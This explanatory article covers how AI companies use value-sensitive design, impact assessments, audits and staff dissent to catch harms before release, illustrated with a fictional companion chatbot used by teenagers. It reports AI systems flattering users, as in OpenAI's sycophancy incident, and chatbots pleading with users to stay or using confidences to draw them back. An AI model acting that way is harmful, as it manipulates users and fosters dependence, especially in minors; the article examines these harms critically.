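# Internal safeguards against harmful AI deployments: design practice and staff dissent

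## How AI products get approved, and who inside can object

Internal safeguards against harmful AI deployments are the procedures and habits a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) uses to find out that a product could hurt people, and to change or stop it before release. Some are formal, such as a design method, a written assessment, or a review before launch. Others depend on an employee noticing a problem and speaking up. Companies mostly decide for themselves when a product is ready, so preventing harm depends a good deal on whether these safeguards work.

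AI products can cause several kinds of harm. They can hurt the people who use them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists emotional dependency and misplaced trust among the risks of conversational AI, and rates these risks as greater for children. Products can also hurt indirect stakeholders, people whom a system affects but who do not use it. For *It's about power* (2023), a study of software engineers' ethical concerns, Widder, Zhen and colleagues interviewed an engineer who was ordered to round off GPS coordinates in a program that checked whether properties qualified for insurance. The rounding would have denied cover to some owners, who would never have seen the program. Finally, the most capable models could do harm on a large scale, for instance by helping someone carry out a major cyberattack or build a biological weapon. For these cases, developers publish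 safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards those capabilities trigger.

### A companion chatbot on its way to release

Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot, an app that people talk to for company more than for help with tasks. It plans to give the chatbot a warmer manner and long-term memory, so that it can bring up what a user confided months earlier. The stated users are adults, but some of the engineers know that children use it too. In the usage data, they see homework questions, complaints about teachers, and traffic that jumps when the school day ends.

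The company is fictional, but its plan is fairly ordinary. Microsoft recently refined its policies on systems that keep a "memory" of their users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT flatter people and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI suspected that several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory, had each looked beneficial alone but caused the problem together.

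The plan starts as a proposal from a product manager, who knows the market and the company's targets but knows the users mainly through planning documents. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people at technology and consulting firms, most of whom had worked on responsible AI. They found that product managers tend to hold power over products because they bring together the staff, money and time. Their incentives come from targets such as revenue and monthly users, and one interviewee said these "quarterly goals will get in the way" however much people want to do a good job. Memory and warmth plausibly help meet both targets, since people come back to a chatbot that remembers them.

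Designers, engineers and user researchers then work out the details of the proposal: what the chatbot stores, how long it keeps it, and whether a user can delete it. Together with the product manager they form the product team, which builds the product and which the company judges on shipping it. The team's understanding of users depends on its research, and if the plan specifies adults, the researchers will recruit adults. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of company practice and found that teams rely on ordinary user research and customer support to learn about users, and that companies rarely set up either with harms in mind. When designers disagree about what to include, the product manager, who has a deadline to meet, makes the decision.

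Next the company needs a model. It could train its own, but this one licenses a model from a larger developer and adjusts it. Its engineering managers choose the supplier with cost and schedule in mind. The developer knows how it trained the model and what its safety tests found, but doesn't know that fourteen-year-olds are confiding in the model. The company knows this but knows little about the training. Deng and colleagues, borrowing a term from earlier research, call this an "accountability horizon", beyond which nobody can see who is responsible for what.

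The adjustment determines what "warmer" means in practice. In the method OpenAI describes, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be one of the signals. The engineers who choose and weight the signals therefore decide, in effect, how the chatbot will behave toward users. Higher scores count as success for them, and a teenager's thumbs-up is indistinguishable from anyone else's.

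OpenAI's account is also a fair guide to how AI products are tested. The company runs a new model on fixed sets of questions, has experienced staff talk to it at length, checks it against safety criteria, and then runs an A/B test to see how a small number of users respond to it. As of May 2025, the safety checks that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so they could miss harm to a lonely teenager. The A/B test might well make things worse, since teenagers would probably love the new version and their approval would count in favor of launching it.

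A responsible AI team, whose job is to find and reduce harms from the company's AI products, might ask better questions. But Ali and colleagues found that product teams often consulted such staff only after training the model, and Deng and colleagues report that responsible AI staff commonly work to timetables set by others, which leaves time for only a superficial look. These staff also have their own targets, and several told Ali and colleagues that they were busy devising metrics for fairness or ethics because their companies rewarded work based on metrics.

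The launch decision goes to someone more senior, such as a vice president, who has the test results, the launch date, and perhaps news of a rival's release. In the companies that Ali and colleagues studied, leaders set launch dates with investors' expectations in mind. *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), a summary of the same research from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that some ethics staff asked managers to delay a launch to fix a problem, and the managers declined. The ethics staff lacked stop authority, the power to halt a launch without the consent of those who want it.

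After release, engineers monitor the logs, support staff read the complaints, and the product manager watches the growth figures, on which her performance will be judged. She and her superiors also decide whether to withdraw the product. They can do so quickly if they want to. OpenAI began withdrawing its update four days after it started rolling it out. The engineers in the example learned about the teenagers by monitoring the version already in use. They knew this before anyone wrote the proposal for the next version, but the process doesn't require anyone to ask them about it.

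Much of this evidence comes from people whose job is to raise objections, and who would be expected to dwell on the obstacles. A director outside that line of work told Ali and colleagues that his company reviewed its launches and that ethical problems "rarely surface", although academics had repeatedly criticised the algorithms in his part of the business for racial bias. Still, more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues read mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other development. The review also found progress since 2023, with more specialised roles and more routine procedures. However, most of the studies concern older, predictive kinds of machine learning, and researchers have done little research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It is uncertain how far the findings apply to the makers of the most capable models.

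### Three design practices, and dissent

Value-sensitive design is a method for identifying the people a technology affects and what matters to them, and turning this into design requirements. A team using it for the chatbot would consider not only adult subscribers but also teenagers, their parents, and friends whose secrets users type in and the chatbot stores. One requirement might be that the chatbot does not store what users tell it about other people.

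An impact assessment is a structured document that a company writes before releasing a system. It describes the system's purpose, the people it affects, its possible harms and the planned remedies. At some companies, according to Stanford HAI, the product team fills one in early and the ethics team reads it. If the use is sensitive, the two teams then examine the risks together, and if they find a risk of unfair treatment, the ethics team stays involved until the end. Ali favours this arrangement because it can give the ethics team more authority, but she warns that product teams may tick off steps they were willing to take anyway. In the example, much depends on whether the person filling in the form describes the affected people in detail or just writes "adults".

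In a launch review, people outside the product team examine a product and recommend or decide whether the company releases it. Microsoft counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, in addition to more than 450 reviews of uses it classes as sensitive. Reviewers' power varies a lot. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) draws on interviews to describe eight review boards, three of which had no decision-making power.

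Staff dissent is any act by which employees oppose a company decision, from a remark in a meeting to resignation. Because it happens outside the formal approval procedure, employees can use it to raise facts that the procedure doesn't cover. Whether a problem gets noticed depends partly on who works at the company. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners and found that marginalised groups, including women, people of colour and disabled people, reported ethical concerns more often. Practitioners in general often lacked the support they needed to deal with such concerns.

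Unease doesn't reliably lead to opposition, though. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) summarises a 2024 survey of 421 developers in which more than half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. Yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties". Some of them might refuse if actually given the task, but the survey gives little reason to assume that engineers will stop a bad product just because they dislike it.

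### The kinds of dissent

Employees can object in several ways, and each puts the information in front of different people. Most of the examples below come from Widder and colleagues, who surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 of them. They recruited people who had had ethical concerns, so their study is good evidence of what engineers do, but not of how often they do it.

Dissent within the job means objecting through ordinary work and ordinary managers. One engineer, told to track staff locations through an app on their own phones, proposed turning the tracking off whenever they left the work site. His manager agreed about the privacy problem but rejected the fix as too much work. Another engineer talked his managers out of facial recognition software by citing a shortage of staff, which they were more receptive to than an argument about surveillance. Some engineers refused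 work by asking for another project or by quietly doing the work badly. One refused a rushed update to hospital software because he feared it would endanger patients. He told his manager to write him up or fire him, and management reconsidered whether it needed the update.

A reporting channel is a defined route, sometimes anonymous, for raising a concern outside the normal chain of command. If the chatbot engineers tell their team lead about the teenagers, the concern has to pass through people who have a launch date to meet. They could instead use a channel to someone with no stake in that date, such as a compliance officer, though that person may not have the power to change it.

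Employees can protest collectively through a petition, a walkout or a joint refusal. One interviewee pointed out that a large group has more leverage, because management may feel it can't do without that many of its staff. Only one of the 21 interviewees brought up unionisation as a remedy, and he had tried to organise alone.

Staff can disclose a concern outside the company to a regulator, a court, a legislator or a journalist. One engineer who suspected that a client meant to break the rules asked for all the project documents, planning to take them to the FBI, but he never went.

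Employees who resign usually lose their influence over the product, and the work often continues without them. One respondent who turned down a contract saw the company hire someone else, and felt it would have been more ethical to accept and do the job badly. Resignation can work when the project depends on the person who leaves. A contractor in the study heard that his client had cancelled the project after he quit.

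Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A report to the compliance office can be whistleblowing, as can a letter to a regulator, though people often use the word only for leaks to the press. Retaliation is harm done to an employee for raising a concern, and it can follow any of these acts. When the engineer with the GPS coordinates proposed a third answer, "maybe", for properties near a boundary, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

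### Silence and overruling

Design methods, assessments and reviews depend on the information people put into them. If every document about the chatbot describes its users as adults, a conscientious reviewer will assess it as a product for adults and approve it, and the file will show no mistake by the reviewer. What happens when the people who hold the decisive information don't provide it, or when they do and their superiors overrule them?

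New Mexico's attorney general alleges that Meta, driven by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, overruled its safety staff in this way, according to the Reuters report *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). The state obtained internal messages from early 2024, when Meta was releasing AI companions. In them, the head of child safety policy called it indefensible to offer adults romantic chatbots that play minors, and an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

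Meta calls this cherry-picking. It points to passages in which Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots from younger users and bar adults from creating underage romantic ones. The documents cited in the filing include nothing he wrote. On either account, the company's specialists had put their objections in writing by the time the product was reaching the public. Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions in January 2026, pending a new version.

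## Value-sensitive design

Meta's child safety staff objected to AI companions that the company was already releasing. At that stage, an objection can only lead the company to restrict, delay or withdraw an existing product. In value-sensitive design, the team asks at the start of the work whom a product might hurt, when they can still choose different features.

Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began to develop value-sensitive design at the University of Washington around 1990, for computer systems in general. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, defines "value" as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". This definition covers morning tea as well as privacy, but the paper emphasizes values with moral import and gives designers a starting list of thirteen, including human welfare, privacy, autonomy, informed consent and calmness.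 A design team moves back and forth between conceptual, empirical and technical investigations.

### The three investigations

In the conceptual investigation, the team works out whom the technology affects and which values are at stake. It lists the direct stakeholders, who use the system or its output, and the indirect stakeholders, whom designers often forget. Friedman and colleagues give the example of computerised medical records, which designers often planned around insurers, hospitals and doctors, with too little thought for patients' privacy. For each group, the team lists the likely benefits and harms and the value behind each one. It then defines the important values precisely enough to check whether a design respects them. Almost anyone could count as an indirect stakeholder, so the founders suggest giving priority to people whom the system affects strongly and to large groups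 whom it affects somewhat.

In the empirical investigation, the team studies what those people want and do. It can use interviews, surveys, experiments or usage records, and it looks for gaps between what people say and how they behave. The founders recommend asking "Why?" often. In their example, an older person dislikes a video system that lets relatives look in on her home. Asked why, she says she doesn't mind her family knowing she has a visitor, but she does mind them knowing who it is. A designer who didn't ask why would miss that a system could reassure the family without identifying the visitor.

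Designers also need to study indirect stakeholders, the people who are affected by a system but don't use it. Kahn, Friedman and colleagues tested a large screen showing a live view of a public plaza as a substitute for an office window. People crossing the plaza didn't know they were on camera, so the researchers surveyed 750 of them and interviewed another 30. More women than men worried about the invasion of privacy, whether one person or millions would see the images.

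In the technical investigation, the team can examine which values an existing product's features support or obstruct, or build new features to support a value. For instance, a video link between offices can show a blurred picture, which protects the privacy of the person at the desk, or a sharp one, which lets colleagues see more of what that person is doing.

Friedman, Edward Felten and colleagues combined the investigations in a project on cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. They began by defining informed consent, drawing on guidelines for research on human subjects. A person consents properly if she receives accurate information about the likely benefits and harms, understands it, acts without coercion, is mentally capable of deciding, and has a clear chance to refuse or to withdraw later.

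The researchers used these criteria to examine how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had changed between 1995 and 1999. Cookies had become more visible and users had more options. But both browsers still accepted every cookie by default without telling the user. Neither explained what harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring. Internet Explorer users could refuse third-party cookies only one at a time.

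The team then redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape. Each time a site set a cookie, an entry appeared in a sidebar, red for third parties and green for the rest, and clicking it opened a tool for managing that cookie. Trials during development exposed a problem with the original definition. People who face too many requests for consent start accepting or refusing them without thinking. So the researchers added another criterion, minimal distraction, and adjusted the design to meet it.

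The project is a good example of how researchers can use each investigation to correct the others, but it is weaker evidence about companies. It was a proof of concept, and because Mozilla's code was open, the researchers could change it without persuading an employer that the change was worth the money.

### The companion chatbot, worked through

The teenagers who use the companion chatbot are direct stakeholders, whether or not the company wants them. Friedman and colleagues mention children as people who may be less able to judge a product, and whose interests therefore need a representative or an advocate during design. A first list might look like this:

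| Group | Possible benefit | Possible harm | Values at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult subscribers (direct) | Company, a sense of being known | Dependence, exposure of secrets | Welfare, autonomy, privacy |
| Teenagers (direct) | Somewhere to talk without embarrassment | Dependence while they are still learning to make friends | Welfare, autonomy, identity |
| Parents (indirect) | A child who has some support | Not knowing where the child takes serious problems | Trust, the child's welfare |
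| Friends whom users talk about (indirect) | Little | The company keeps their secrets without asking them | Privacy, informed consent |

The main conflict is between closeness and independence. A chatbot's warm manner and long memory make users feel known, which is what they come for. The same features can make the chatbot hard to leave and other people seem less appealing. To design for independence, the team could define it as a user's ability to end a conversation when she chooses and to keep taking her problems to people as well.

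Interviewing people about a product that doesn't exist yet is difficult. In *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, Liao and Muller (2019), both at IBM, tried giving them unfinished stories. In one, two parents are shopping for a robot nanny, and the reader writes which personality they choose for it. Liao and Muller found that interviews about these choices brought out people's reasons, but they had tried the technique with only six volunteers and in a short workshop, so it is more a demonstration than a test. The chatbot team could write a story in which a fourteen-year-old tells her chatbot at midnight that she has to sleep. Teenagers and parents would each write the chatbot's reply, and the team would ask them why they wrote it.

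Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat a conflict as a constraint on the design, and usually not as a choice of one value over the other. The team would therefore look for a chatbot that is warm during the conversation but doesn't hold on to people. Two requirements could follow:

- **The chatbot lets users leave.** Testers write 500 conversations that end with the user saying goodbye, half of them in a teenager's voice. The version fails if more than 1% of the replies plead, express hurt or open a new topic to keep the user talking.
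- **The chatbot never uses a confidence to bring a user back.** Testers open accounts, confide a worry, stay away for two weeks and read every notification. The version fails if any notification mentions the worry.

The figures are invented, but a requirement needs some figure, because no version of the product could fail a test as vague as "respects users' independence". Both requirements leave the chatbot's memory and warmth in place, but they would probably reduce the time people spend with it. The company judges its product manager partly on the number of monthly users.

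### IEEE 7000

A team does not have to finish this exercise or record its decisions. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards, spent five years developing a procedure that leaves a record outsiders can audit. It published the procedure as IEEE 7000 in 2021, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2022. The standard draws on work by Sarah Spiekermann, who calls applying it "value-based engineering".

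A team following it begins by describing the system, the setting in which people will use it, everyone it affects, and how much control the company has over its outside partners, which for the chatbot company means the developer that supplies the model. Next the team looks for values from several moral perspectives. It lists benefits and harms to direct and indirect stakeholders, as a utilitarian would. It considers what the product might do to users' characters, for example whether a companion that is always available makes a teenager less patient with friends who aren't. It also checks for breaches of duty and for concerns specific to the local culture. The team then groups its findings by value and ranks the groups.

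The team derives "ethical value requirements", which may concern the technology or the organisation, from the ranked values. It then analyses risks to turn these into detailed system requirements. High-risk systems get a fuller impact assessment. An auditor should be able to trace the goodbye test back to the requirement that users can leave freely, and from there to the value of independence. The auditor should also be able to trace forward from the values and find any that never led to a requirement. In value-based engineering, top managers should also take part, and the company should consider giving up an investment if it can't resolve an ethical problem.

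Austrian Standards has certified individuals in the procedure since 2024. The City of Vienna announced that year that it would use the procedure on its web portal for residents, and a training provider has used it to assess a roll-out of business software. The European Defence Agency recommends it for military AI. None of these organisations makes leading AI models, and announcements don't show whether the products became safer. An auditor can confirm that the team handled every value on its list, but an auditor who sees only the file has no obvious way to learn about a group the team left out.

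### Values levers, and what practitioners report

Practitioners tend to see value-sensitive design as slow and dependent on specialists. Katie Shilton proposed an easier way to start, as Varanasi and Goyal explain in *It is currently hodgepodge* (2023). Her "values levers" are open-ended team activities that get people talking about values during ordinary work. A user researcher might show colleagues at a planning meeting a clip of a user struggling, or an engineer might fill in a standard information sheet about a model and find that nobody knows whose data went into the model.

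Varanasi and Goyal interviewed 23 people with experience of responsible AI work at 10 organisations, including engineers, designers, product managers and policy advisers. They identified ten approaches these practitioners used. One user researcher had colleagues argue for the values of roles other than their own, which brought out disagreements early, and then had them agree on a short list of values. An engineer working on a health model in India arranged visits to the communities that would use it. At one company, staff could book half an hour with an expert and a facilitator. When a team there disagreed about how to explain the system's recommendations, the expert asked them to imagine a woman who has had a miscarriage being told clearly why she is seeing content about babies.

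The same interviews show how much this work depends on volunteers. Eight participants had started or experienced efforts initiated by staff rather than management, and one called the people behind them "responsible innovation vigilantes". They did this work on top of their jobs, often without official recognition, and two participants described giving it up. Staff had less input where management ran the effort. One engineer said that by the time a project reached him, more senior people had already cleared its ethics. Most participants were comfortable discussing privacy and security, which had established procedures, but teams tended to drop values that were unfamiliar or hard to measure.

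Clients could also stop a team from acting on its values. One team building software to control street lights wanted to give priority to higher-crime areas so that they wouldn't go dark. The client replied that people there would only vandalise the lights again and that repairs would pile up. The proposal went into a backlog, and the team stopped pursuing it.

All this is self-reported by people who already cared about the subject. It is good evidence that levers start conversations, but much weaker evidence of how often those conversations change a product.

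For *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (2024), Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues ran four online workshops, each two and a half hours long, with 17 early-career AI researchers, 16 of them students. Participants matched the cards in a Nokia toolkit to the thirteen values named by the founders of value-sensitive design, and their answers agreed with the study team's on 17 of 20 cards. Sadek and colleagues conclude that the values of value-sensitive design and responsible AI largely coincide. But the agreed list included only six of the thirteen values and left out autonomy, so a team that relied on these cards for a companion chatbot might never consider the conflict between closeness and independence.

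Participants also listed ways to make a fictional health chatbot responsible. Those who started with Nokia's toolkit came up with 84 ideas, then 35 more with a toolkit from MIT. Those who started with MIT's came up with 42, then 69 more with Nokia's. Nokia's toolkit had 20 cards and MIT's had seven, which may explain much of the difference. Two of the study's four authors worked for Nokia. The participants' complaints are perhaps more useful than the counts. One noticed that Nokia's tool would report good progress whatever the user typed. Another described the toolkit as a series of "have you considered this?" questions, to which the answer was "no, and I didn't have time to".

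More recent work hasn't settled whether the method improves commercial products. In *Design Patterns for the Common Good*, Conwill, Levis and colleagues (2025) adapted it to find features of social media that encourage good habits, using Catholic social teaching as their guide to what is good. They described seven such features to 24 researchers and industry practitioners, who mostly agreed that the features embodied the intended virtues. This tested the idea's appeal to technologists rather than a product. No published trial seems to compare commercial products built with value-sensitive design to similar ones built without it.

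### Whose values, and on what authority?

Suppose a fourteen-year-old sincerely says she wants a chatbot that begs her to stay. A team that takes its values from its stakeholders would have to count this as one of them. According to Conwill and colleagues, the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that asking stakeholders what they value can't separate "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims". A designer who knows what people want still needs a reason to think she ought to provide it.

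Manders-Huits and other critics would add an explicit ethical theory to the method. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes one such attempt by Aimee van Wynsberghe, who based the design of care robots on attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. It is doubtful that applying these principles closely to the setting will resolve any conflict that comes up, as the approach seems to assume. Attentiveness to a lonely teenager is a reason for the chatbot to ask how yesterday's exam went, but also a reason to worry that she is waiting for it to ask.

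Friedman and David Hendry, who wrote a book on the method in 2019, decline to adopt a single theory. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* says this is because moral discourse is "rife with disagreement" anyway. They now commit the method to human well-being, justice and dignity. Borning, Friedman and Kahn had found a more practical answer in earlier work on UrbanSim, a program that predicts how cities will grow. The team committed in advance to fairness, accountability and democracy, and left residents and planners to weigh contested aims such as affordable housing and property rights. A chatbot company could likewise commit to children's welfare before interviewing anyone. The teenager's wish would still be worth knowing because it shows how strong the pull is, but it wouldn't decide the design.

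This reply makes another objection more pressing, because it lets the designers choose the values. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* lists among the method's main problems that it can hide the voice of the people applying it, and so claim a moral authority they don't have. Whoever drew up the chatbot's table made such choices, and included no row for teachers or for the support staff who read distressing messages all day. Liao and Muller also note a criticism that the founders' list leans towards Western, liberal values.

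Designers have to choose, but they can let others challenge the choice. They can publish the list of stakeholders, bring in an advocate for children, and let people write their own endings to the midnight story. A technique called "value dams and flows" also gives minorities some protection. The team first discards any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose, then favours the remaining options that many people like. If one parent in ten strongly objected to notifications about a child's confidences, the team would drop the notifications even if most teenagers enjoyed them, but it would learn of the objection only if it consulted parents.

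### When the finding threatens revenue

The hardest conflicts are between values and the company's income. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that values may collide with "economic objectives, power, and other factors", but say designers can still show what an alternative would look like. If a committee claims that only one version of a technical protocol is reasonable, critics can point to a second version that does the job with more privacy. This helps less when managers have seen the alternative and prefer the money than when they have overlooked it. A chatbot business that earns more the longer people talk has a constant reason to prefer the money.

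In *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, Wong (2025) describes a woman he calls Francine, who worked on user experience at a large software company. She and her colleagues learned that a client asking for help with its software was involved in harming migrant families. They drafted a letter explaining why they didn't want to do the work, and Francine felt that her manager supported them. A chief officer replied, in effect, "do your job", and added that an exception would "open a can of worms", since anyone could then refuse work over personal values. Francine had recognised the problem and spoken up, which is what most ethics tools aim for, but the client still got its software because the company hired an outside contractor to help.

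Many designers adapt to this through what Wong, in earlier research, called "soft resistance". They criticise their company's products and argue for users' interests, but mostly in ways the company already permits. For example, a designer who cares about privacy because users do may present it to executives as a regulatory or publicity risk. At the chatbot company, she could describe clinging goodbyes as a legal risk and cite New Mexico's case against Meta. Soft resistance lets people keep their jobs and sometimes get changes made, but it ties their argument to the company's interests. If the lawyers decide the risk is small, the designer loses her best argument, even though the harm to teenagers hasn't changed.

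Wong concludes that researchers should spend less effort on tools for individual designers and more on what he calls infrastructures: the procedures, standards, laws and networks of colleagues that determine whether a designer's finding has any effect. Companies could credit designers' work on values in performance reviews. Standards could also give designers some grounds for being included in discussions, as the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk does by listing user-experience specialists among the people a company should involve. Designers could also add their questions to procedures that already influence decisions, as some fairness advocates have done with privacy assessments. Wong cautions that making this work more visible can expose the people who do it to surveillance or damage their careers. His proposals draw on many studies, but he hasn't tested them together.

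Until a company has such arrangements, value-sensitive design depends on someone who will insist on an unwelcome finding. In the chatbot project, that person would be needed from the first day, to write "teenagers" into a plan that says "adults", knowing that this raises the question of why the company lets them use the chatbot. Employees have many reasons to keep quiet about this. The same person would be needed again if the new version failed the goodbye test shortly before launch, with 6% of its replies begging the user to stay. The product manager could fix the replies and miss the launch date, or raise the limit in the requirements document from 1% to 10% so that the same version would pass.

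## Impact assessments

The product manager needs only her own team's agreement to raise the limit from 1% to 10%. An impact assessment makes it harder to make such a change quietly, because the team has to describe the product and its likely harms in writing before building it, and named reviewers read the assessment.

### Microsoft's form

Microsoft (2022) has published the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* that its product teams must complete. A team begins with the system's "intended uses", the uses the team is designing and testing for. For each one, it describes who will use the system, for what purpose and where, and explains why the system would solve the problem.

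The team then lists stakeholders in a table, with the possible benefits and harms to each. In a guide to the form, Microsoft (2022) calls this table one of the most important parts of the assessment and offers ten prompts for filling it in, such as end users, hackers and passers-by. Like value-sensitive design, the guide divides stakeholders into direct and indirect, and it gives parents as an example of indirect stakeholders. It also lists children among the groups that may need special attention when a team considers fairness.

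Later in the form, the team lists "unsupported uses", which are foreseeable uses that it hasn't designed or tested the system for, or that customers should avoid. It also lists the system's limitations, the ways the system could predictably fail, and how people could misuse it, deliberately or by accident. To prompt ideas, Microsoft suggests imagining a very negative news story about the product. Finally, the team copies all the harms into one table and notes which company requirement covers each harm and how the team might reduce it.

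Microsoft illustrates this with an invented system that predicts how long surgical patients will stay in hospital, so that staff can allocate beds. The imaginary team realises that low-income patients may have gone home early in the past for financial reasons. A model trained on their records could predict short stays for low-income patients who are seriously ill, and they could lose access to a bed. The team plans to compare predictions for low-income patients with those for everyone else, and to reconsider the design if it finds a disparity. A busy team could easily miss this harm without a prompt to think about particular groups. But Microsoft wrote both the questions and the answers, so the example doesn't show how often real teams answer this well.

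Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022), the company's rules for building AI, sets the timetable. The product team completes the form early, typically while defining the product, and gets the required approvals before development starts. The team updates the form at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

Most answers only inform the reviewers, but three questions determine whether the team must report the system to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. The team must do so if any use or misuse of the system could affect a person's legal position or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The office can then impose further requirements through its sensitive uses review. The imaginary hospital team decided that all its listed uses qualified, including one it didn't support, in which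 insurers refuse to pay for stays longer than the system predicted.

The sign-off is less demanding. At a minimum, the product manager verifies that the form is complete. Each reviewer confirms that the document "benefitted from collaborative work", enters a date and can add comments, but the form has no box for rejecting the product. If a system later misses certain release criteria, such as those for human oversight, the Standard requires the team to consult the reviewers and write a plan for managing the gap, but not to delay the release.

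### The chatbot assessed twice

Suppose the chatbot company adopts this form, and two teams fill it in for the same product. One copies "adults" from the product plan. The other includes what the engineers saw in the usage data. The decisive answers might look like this:

| Part of the form | "Adults only" | Teenagers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders | Adult subscribers, friends they talk about | The same, plus teenagers and their parents |
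| Possible harms | Some users rely on the chatbot too much; secrets leak | Teenagers also withdraw from friends, or confide a danger that no adult hears about |
| Unsupported uses | Use by under-18s, which the terms of service forbid | Use by under-18s, which usage data show is already common |
| Could it cause significant psychological injury? | No, adults can stop when they like | Yes |
| Planned remedies | A notice that the chatbot is an AI | Age checks, no long-term memory for likely minors, a route to human help, the goodbye test |
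| What happens next | The reviewers approve and development starts | The team reports the product to the central office and must meet its requirements |

The first team can fill in the form truthfully and still leave teenagers out of the stakeholder table. The terms of service forbid use by under-18s, and the box for unsupported uses is the right place to write that. But the team fills in the stakeholder table once for each *intended* use, so teenagers who appear only as an unsupported use never get their own row. The form does not require the team to state who uses the current version. The Standard has a separate goal on monitoring released systems, which covers new uses, but a reviewer reading this form would have to think of asking whether teenagers obey the terms of service.

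A more careful team could write "adults only" and still answer yes to the question about injury, because adults can also become dependent on a chatbot and Microsoft tells teams to consider misuse as well as intended use. The form therefore doesn't force a team into the first column, but a team can end up there without feeling that it has hidden anything.

Microsoft has since rebuilt its Standard, and the new version would partly fix this. A new Sensitive Interactions Policy covers AI with open-ended conversation, memory, and personalisation across sessions. It requires measures to prevent humanlike behavior and to help users avoid emotional entanglement. Both teams would have to describe these features, so the policy would apply to both and might rule out the plan for a warmer chatbot. The policy gives young people stronger safeguards, but these would presumably still depend on the company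 knowing, and admitting, that young people use the product.

### An international standard and an internal audit

Instead of copying Microsoft, a company can follow ISO/IEC 42005, guidance from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for organisations that develop, provide or use AI (ISO/IEC, 2025). It covers when in a system's life to assess its impacts, how to document the assessment, and how to connect it to the organisation's other work on risk. The British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42005* (2025), includes a classification of harms and benefits and a template in an annex. The standard also aligns with assessments of privacy, human rights and environmental effects, which should reduce duplicate paperwork.

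Unlike Microsoft's form, ISO/IEC 42005 starts with the people whom a system "and its foreseeable applications" can affect. Homework questions in the logs make teenage use clearly foreseeable, so the chatbot team would have to consider teenagers from the beginning. But the standard is only guidance, and a team that wants to describe a narrow set of applications probably can.

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed a procedure that relies less on what the product team chooses to write. The assessors are internal auditors, employees who don't build the product but can see the company's systems and documents and talk to its staff. The audit has five stages:

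1. **Scoping.** The auditors examine the intended use, compare it with the company's stated principles and consider what social harm could follow.
2. **Mapping.** They find out who works on the product and who has a stake in it, and interview the people building it.
3. **Collecting artifacts.** They gather the documents that the work should have produced, such as descriptions of the training data and the model's performance.
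4. **Testing.** They try to make the product fail, and rank the possible failures by likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles, draw up a plan for reducing the risks and write a report.

The company can use the results to abandon a product whose risks outweigh its benefits. For the chatbot, the interviews would probably matter most, because an auditor who spent half an hour with the engineers who read the logs would likely hear about the teenagers. But auditors still work for the company, and an audit takes far more time than a form. Raji and colleagues illustrated the procedure with invented products, so their paper proposes a method but gives no evidence of what audits achieve.

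European Union law requires organisations to assess data processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and very large online platforms to assess systemic risks. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU is phasing in, also require public bodies and some private deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights. Since January 2026, California's privacy regulations have required businesses to assess the risks of activities such as selling personal data or using automated tools for significant decisions about people.

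### Do assessments work?

Some evidence, mostly from small studies away from real products, suggests that assessments help people notice harms. For *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), Johnson and Heidari ran an exercise with 38 students in a university course on the ethics of AI. They gave the students roles, such as product manager or machine learning scientist, and each team filled in one of three existing forms for one of two imaginary generative AI systems. Questionnaires before and after suggested that the exercise could change how students saw the risks and how much responsibility they thought AI experts had for dealing with them. The students also had doubts about whether the forms were practical and would do much to foresee or reduce harm. Every team used a form, so the study can't separate the effect of the form from the effect of discussing the product, and the students weren't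 under pressure to meet a launch date.

Developer teams often struggle even to begin an impact assessment, according to *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024). Anyone assessing a particular use has to piece together information from separate assessments of models, systems and algorithms.

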